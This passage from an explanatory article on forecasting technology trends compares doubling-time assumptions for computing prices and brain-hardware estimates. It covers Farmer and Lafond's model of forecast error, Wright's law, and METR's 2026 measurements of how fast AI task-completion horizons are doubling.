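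| Source of error | Factor | Doublings | Years at 1 year | Years at 18 months | Years at 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting price in 2015 | 3 | 1.6 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Brain estimate ten times too low | 10 | 3.3 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Pooling equipment (Moravec) | 100 | 6.6 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| Bostrom's two brain estimates | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Budget of $1 million or $1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
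| Full range of brain estimates | 10^16 | 53 | 53 | 80 | 106 |

Assuming a doubling time of two years instead of one delays the forecast date by one year for each doubling needed. At eighteen months per doubling, a thousandfold error in another estimate, such as the brain's computing power, moves the date by fifteen years. The doubling time therefore matters more for targets more than about fifteen doublings away, a gain of more than 33,000-fold. Bostrom's lower target is only six doublings from his starting machine, so the brain estimate matters more. His upper target is close to fifteen doublings away. The doubling time matters more for Moravec's target and for fifty-year projections such as Bell and Gray's.

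The choice of doubling time should barely move the date for a target that is nearly in reach, as long as growth continues. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* put the price of enough disk storage for a brain's contents at $300 to $3,000 in 2015. A fall from $3,000 to $1,000 is only 1.6 halvings, which would take just over two years at the long-run rate of a tenfold fall every 4.6 years. But disk prices had barely fallen since 2011. If the $3,000 figure stands for 100 terabytes, the same storage still cost about $1,650 in 2026.

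### AI Impacts' estimate of 2015

Grace's article later applied the method to prices instead of speeds. She estimated that computing power of one floating-point operation per second cost about 10^-13 dollars an hour, and multiplied this by several estimates of the brain's computing power. She first converted Moravec's estimate from instructions to floating-point operations, which gave about 3 × 10^13 a second and a price of $3 an hour. She then asked when the computing power in each estimate would cost less than a worker paid $100 an hour, assuming that prices would keep falling tenfold every four years, or by half every 14 months.

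The table repeats her calculation and adds two slower rates.

| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Cost per hour in 2015 | Tenfold in 4 years (Grace) | Halving in 2 years | Tenfold in 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^13 (Moravec) | $3 | 2009 | 2005 | 1997 |
| 10^16 (Kurzweil, 2005) | $1,000 | 2019 | 2022 | 2027 |
| 10^18 (Sandberg and Bostrom) | $100,000 | 2027 | 2035 | 2051 |
| 10^22 (Sandberg and Bostrom) | $1 billion | 2043 | 2062 | 2099 |
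| 10^25 (Sandberg and Bostrom) | $1 trillion | 2055 | 2082 | 2135 |

In the first row, a slower rate makes the date earlier. Hardware at $3 an hour was already cheaper than the worker, so the formula gives a date in the past, and at a slower rate prices must have crossed the threshold longer ago. In the other rows, the gap between the dates from Grace's rate and those from a two-year halving time grows from three years to twenty-seven. At her rate, the choice of brain estimate still matters more than the choice of halving time, since it spreads the dates over 46 years.

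Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 dates show the effect of choosing a different price series. They asked when a project with $1 million could afford a brain model at each of three levels of detail. From least to most detailed, supercomputer prices gave 2019, 2033 and 2044, while ordinary computer prices gave 2042, 2068 and 2087. The intervals between the dates imply doubling times of about 1.1 years for supercomputers and 1.9 years for ordinary computers. The gap widens from 23 years for the least detailed model to 43 years for the most detailed.

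AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) applies the formula to ranges of values. It divides the performance per dollar of a human brain by that of current hardware to get the gap, and assumes growth of 16 to 78% a year. The results run from 14 years in the past to 41 years in the future. The 41-year result comes from the largest gap, about 430-fold, and the slowest growth. At 78% a year the same gap would close in under eleven years, so the slow growth rate accounts for most of the 41 years.

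### When the rate changes partway

Grace knew of no evidence that progress had slowed. But AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* (2017) found that the price of the cheapest hardware was falling tenfold only every 10 to 16 years. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) gives the earlier rate as tenfold every four years over about a quarter of a century.

Suppose computing per dollar grows tenfold every four years (a doubling time of 1.2 years) for twelve years, and then tenfold every twelve years (a doubling time of 3.6 years). A forecaster who assumes a two-year doubling time throughout gets the following dates, in years from the start.

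| Gain needed | Reached in year | Two-year forecast | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 13 | 5 years too late |
| 1,000 | 12 | 20 | 8 years too late |
| 10,000 | 24 | 27 | 3 years too late |
| 32,000 | 30 | 30 | almost none |
| 100,000 | 36 | 33 | 3 years too early |
| 1 million | 48 | 40 | 8 years too early |

After ten years, computing per dollar has grown 316-fold, about ten times the 32-fold growth the forecaster expected. After thirty years the forecast is almost exactly right, because growth in the last twenty years was slower than expected and the two errors cancel. Someone who correctly measured the fast early rate and kept using it would have expected the thirty-year gain of 32,000-fold in year 18, twelve years too early.

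The forecast is right when the average doubling time since the start equals the assumed one. If the fast phase lasts a years with doubling time T₁, the slow phase has doubling time T₂ and the forecaster assumes T, this happens in year

a × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂) / (1/T − 1/T₂)

In the example, that is 12 × (0.833 − 0.278) / (0.5 − 0.278), or 30. A fast phase of eight years would bring it forward to year 20. The slow rate has an even larger effect. As the time for a tenfold gain rises from 10 to 16 years, the range AI Impacts gives, the result falls from year 36 to year 26. With the 2.46-year doubling time that Epoch AI measured for graphics processors, it is about year 54. Assuming a two-year doubling time is therefore a good guess for a thirty-year forecast only if the slowdown is severe.

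Growth might also stop altogether. Sandberg built a statistical model of when brain emulation, a working software copy of a brain, might become feasible. If emulation ever arrives, the model gives even odds that it does so before 2059. In the model, the cost of computing approaches a permanent floor by about 2040. In Overcoming Bias' *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Hanson mainly objects that the model requires this floor so soon. If there is such a floor, the waiting-time formula gives no date for any target still too expensive at that price, whatever doubling time the forecaster chose.

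## How uncertain is an extrapolated doubling time?

Even with twenty to forty years of price data, the halving time for disks or memory chips is uncertain by half a year or more, and the date when prices will have fallen a thousandfold is uncertain by a decade or more. Forecasters who fit a straight line miss most of this uncertainty, because the method assumes that a technology that departs from its trend soon returns to it. Artificial intelligence (AI) forecasters now have the same problem, since their estimates of doubling times range from three to six and a half months depending on where the data start.

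### Fitting a straight line

A quantity that grows at a constant rate follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The forecaster takes the natural logarithm y of each measurement and finds the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible. Its slope is

b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t is the year and a bar marks an average. The doubling time is ln 2 / b, and extending the line gives the forecast. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a review of 25 studies that extrapolate trends, note that success depends on choosing a suitable curve.

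The usual standard error of the slope is

s / √Σ(t − t̄)²

where s is the typical distance of a point from the line. For twenty yearly points the square root is about 26. If prices fall at a continuous rate of 0.58 a year and s is 0.32, the standard error is only 0.012. Two standard errors either way give a halving time between 1.15 and 1.25 years, which looks very precise.

The calculation assumes that each year's deviation from the line has no effect on the next year's. The stall in disk prices from 2010 to 2012 shows why this is doubtful. Under the straight-line model, prices should then have fallen unusually fast until they returned to the old line. If they instead resumed their usual rate of decline from the higher level, they reached every later price behind the old schedule.

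### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use a model in which such setbacks last:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, μ (the drift) is the average yearly change in y, and n is a random shock with a standard deviation of K. Each year's change is added to the previous year's value, so the shocks accumulate.

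To estimate the drift from m yearly changes, the forecaster subtracts the first value of y from the last and divides by m. The values in between cancel out, so Coffee's line through two Intel chips was a legitimate estimate under this model. Its main weakness was that the chips were only about five years apart.

For a forecast τ years ahead, the expected squared error in y is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

- The τ term comes from future shocks, which nobody can predict. It would remain even if the forecaster knew the true drift.
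- The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the drift. The estimate has a standard error of K/√m, and the forecast repeats the same mistake every year for τ years.
- K measures how much the yearly changes vary. Since the forecaster has to estimate K too, Farmer and Lafond multiply the result by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which matters only when m is small.

With K at 0.32 and m at 19, the standard error of the drift is 0.073, six times the figure from the straight-line formula.

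The two terms in the bracket are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. In longer forecasts, uncertainty about the rate contributes more to the expected squared error than future shocks do. For example, if growth is measured over ten years and projected for fifty, τ is 50 and τ²/m is 250, so five-sixths of the expected squared error comes from the rate.

Good and bad years also tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by letting part of each year's shock, a fraction θ, carry over into the next year. The bracket (τ + τ²/m) then becomes

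[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

At θ = 0.63, the value that best fits their data, the squared error is nearly twice as large over long periods.

### The test on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. For each one, they pretended to be in a past year, estimated the drift and K from the five previous yearly changes, and forecast the cost up to twenty years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

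The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts. Without the carry-over between years, the model predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones. With θ at 0.63, it matched the size and spread of the errors. Beyond eleven years, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast, which is some sign of bias, but few of the records were long enough to test this.

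Forecast errors shrank as Farmer and Lafond raised the fitting period, m, from 4 to 16, the longest they tested in detail. This supports averaging over many years instead of trusting the latest rate, but only four of the 53 records are for computer hardware or similar electronics. More than half are for chemicals, whose costs mostly fell by less than 10% a year. A break as sharp as the one in disk density after 2011 may be rarer in that kind of industry.

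The technologies that improved fastest were also the least predictable. On average, K was about three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. Computing prices fell far faster than most others in the sample, so forecasts of them should have larger errors.

### Dates for a thousandfold fall in price

The table applies the model to three of Farmer and Lafond's price records, with θ at 0.63. The ranges extend two standard deviations either way, which should cover about 95% of outcomes if the model is right.

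| Price | Years of data | Halving time | Range | Years until a thousandfold fall | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | 20 | 1.2 years | 0.9–1.8 | 12 | 7–22 |
| Transistors | 38 | 1.4 years | 1.1–1.8 | 14 | 9–21 |
| DRAM | 37 | 1.5 years | 1.1–2.5 | 15 | 8–34 |

For DRAM, the best estimate of the halving time is eighteen months, but two years is well within the range. The range of dates is narrower for disks than for DRAM, despite the shorter record, because disk prices fell faster and varied less from year to year.

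A forecaster using the disk figures in 1998, when a gigabyte cost just under $70, would have predicted a price of 7 cents in about 2010, with a range from 2005 to 2020. The price was still 10 cents in 2012 and about 2 cents in 2018, so it passed 7 cents a few years after 2010 but within the range.

A forecast from 1998 to 2026 would have done much worse. Its central estimate is an 11-million-fold fall in price, with a range from 8,000-fold to 16 billion-fold. Disk prices fell about 4,200-fold, or roughly 8,000-fold after inflation, which is at the low end of that range. The price record may include years after 1998, so this is not a strict test of what a forecaster could have known, but it does show that even a correct method leaves the price of a gigabyte 28 years ahead very uncertain.

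### Does progress follow time or production?

Every forecast so far assumes that costs fall with time, regardless of how much the industry produces. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed instead that costs fall with experience. Under Wright's law, each doubling of the total number of units ever made cuts the unit cost by the same percentage.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared six such rules on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They fitted every rule to the data before a given year and scored its forecasts for later years. Wright's law did best, closely followed by Moore's law in the general sense of a steady exponential fall in cost. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the final comparison. Forecast errors varied about ten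 times as much between technologies as between rules, so choosing a steady technology improves a forecast far more than choosing the best rule.

The two laws performed alike because production also tends to grow exponentially. If total output grows at a continuous rate g and cost falls at a rate r, then

output ∝ e^(gt) and cost ∝ e^(−rt), so cost ∝ output^(−r/g)

Under Wright's law, cost falls as cumulative production grows, while under Moore's law it falls exponentially with time. As long as production grows at a constant rate g, nobody can tell from the data which law is true. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise finds that when one law predicts too much progress, the other usually does too, by a similar amount.

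Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when production speeds up or slows down. A slump in demand slows the fall in cost under Wright's law but makes no difference under Moore's law. Tuomi's expectation that progress would slow once computing took up a larger share of the economy fits Wright's law better. But a forecaster who used Wright's law in the 1990s would also have needed a forecast of production, which would have added its own errors. Nagy and colleagues had too few examples of production departing from exponential growth to settle which law is more accurate.

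### Scores for old forecasts

Another way to judge long-range forecasts is to count how many came true. In 2002 R. E. Albright reviewed technology forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright suggested that by 1967 computing capabilities had been rising, and costs falling, for long enough to make accurate forecasts possible.

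Kott and Perconti found something similar in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five sets of 1990s writings, including a novel, a magazine article and the findings of a US Army project. Ten senior army scientists scored the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as available if any country had tested a complete working system, put it on sale or begun to use it.

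The average score was 0.76. Statements about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. This gap is probably not due to chance, but the evidence is weaker if half-true statements count as wrong.

These scores support forecasts that computers would keep improving, but provide little evidence about the rate. A statement that something will exist by 2020 is equally true whether it arrived in 2005 or 2019, so the scoring favours cautious rates. Coffee's processor forecast for 2005 would be scored as fully correct, although PC processors had passed the projected clock rate years earlier. Kott and Perconti also left out vague statements, removed the forecasters' qualifications and did not count technologies that nobody had predicted, which they regard as a serious gap.

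Kott and Perconti cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues that used a stricter test, counting a forecast as successful only if the actual wait for the event was within 30% of the predicted wait. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those for eleven years or more ahead did.

The waiting time is proportional to the doubling time, so this test can distinguish between some of the rates in the earlier sections. For a target ten doublings away, a forecaster who assumes two years per doubling predicts a wait of 20 years. If the true doubling time is eighteen months, the target is reached after 15 years, and the forecast passes because its error is only 25% of the predicted wait. If the true doubling time is one year, the target is reached after 10 years, and the forecast fails with an error of 50%. A forecaster who assumes eighteen months when the true doubling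 time is two years narrowly fails, because the target is reached after 20 years instead of the predicted 15, an error of 33%.

### The doubling time of AI task lengths

AI forecasters face the same choice that Moravec's and Gray's data presented in the 1990s, but with much shorter doubling times. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks these systems can complete. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, or estimates how long they would need, then fits a curve relating each system's success rate to task length. A system's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

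In a January table, METR (2026) gave three doubling times for the time horizon of the leading systems. The last column below shows the time until a system could complete a task that takes a person a working month, or 167 hours. It is calculated with the waiting-time formula, starting from the horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes listed in METR's table for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

| Start of the fit | Doubling time | With METR's earlier task set | Growth in a year | Wait for one-month tasks |
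|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 197 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 2.7 years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 165 days | 7-fold | 1.8 years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 109 days | 17-fold | 1.2 years |

The choice of tasks also matters. METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and doubled the number that take people eight hours or more. This lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend since 2023 steeper. The 2019 fit barely changed, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the three earliest models.

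METR corrected the horizons soon afterwards, explaining in a March note that its curve-fitting had included an unnecessary penalty on steep curves (METR, 2026). Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a month of progress at the fastest of the three rates. Excluding the tasks that METR had made public lowered the corrected horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. A few tasks on which the model did very well account for most of the difference. METR considers the selection of tasks the largest source of error, often a factor of two in either direction.

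By May, the test could no longer reliably measure the best systems. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its running chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The doubling time is less sensitive to such problems than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could still change if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people,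 because their times would make those tasks look too short.

The starting year still affects the doubling time most, changing it by a factor of more than two. METR first publicized the long-run figure of seven months. By November 2026 four months had become a common choice, close to the fit that starts in 2023. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) even attributes the four-month figure to METR's original chart, much as writers in the 1990s attributed eighteen months to Moore. Some forecasters accepted that progress had been faster since 2024 but expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027. They thought part of the speedup came from a rapid rise in spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which could not continue for long.

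Farmer and Lafond's results give some support to the longest fit, since their forecasts improved when they used more years of data. But their model assumes that the underlying rate never changes. If AI progress sped up in 2024, a fit from 2019 averages two different rates and will underestimate the current one. A fit from 2024 covers only about two years, so by their formula, uncertainty about the rate adds as much error to a two-year forecast as future shocks do.

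According to METR's chart notes, an exponential fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date). METR also decided against a logistic curve, which levels off, because it had seen no sign of a slowdown. Until growth starts to slow, small changes in the data can greatly change the level at which a fitted logistic curve flattens.

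A trend in test tasks may also not carry over to ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's trend does not, because data from OpenAI and Google show AI systems handling much shorter tasks in real research than the trend implies. He reports that the length of task AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Four months is a short period, but his objection would hold even if METR had measured its trend perfectly.

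METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. According to Newsroom America, it added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially. AI systems did worse where success depends on judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

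Earlier that month METR had also reported on Anthropic, after studying the company's internal data from August to October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thought it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. In the January table, by contrast, the years from 2024 onwards had looked unusually fast compared with those since 2019. The report used a different measure, an index of benchmark results, so the two findings do not strictly conflict, but both apparent accelerations depend on the years chosen for comparison.
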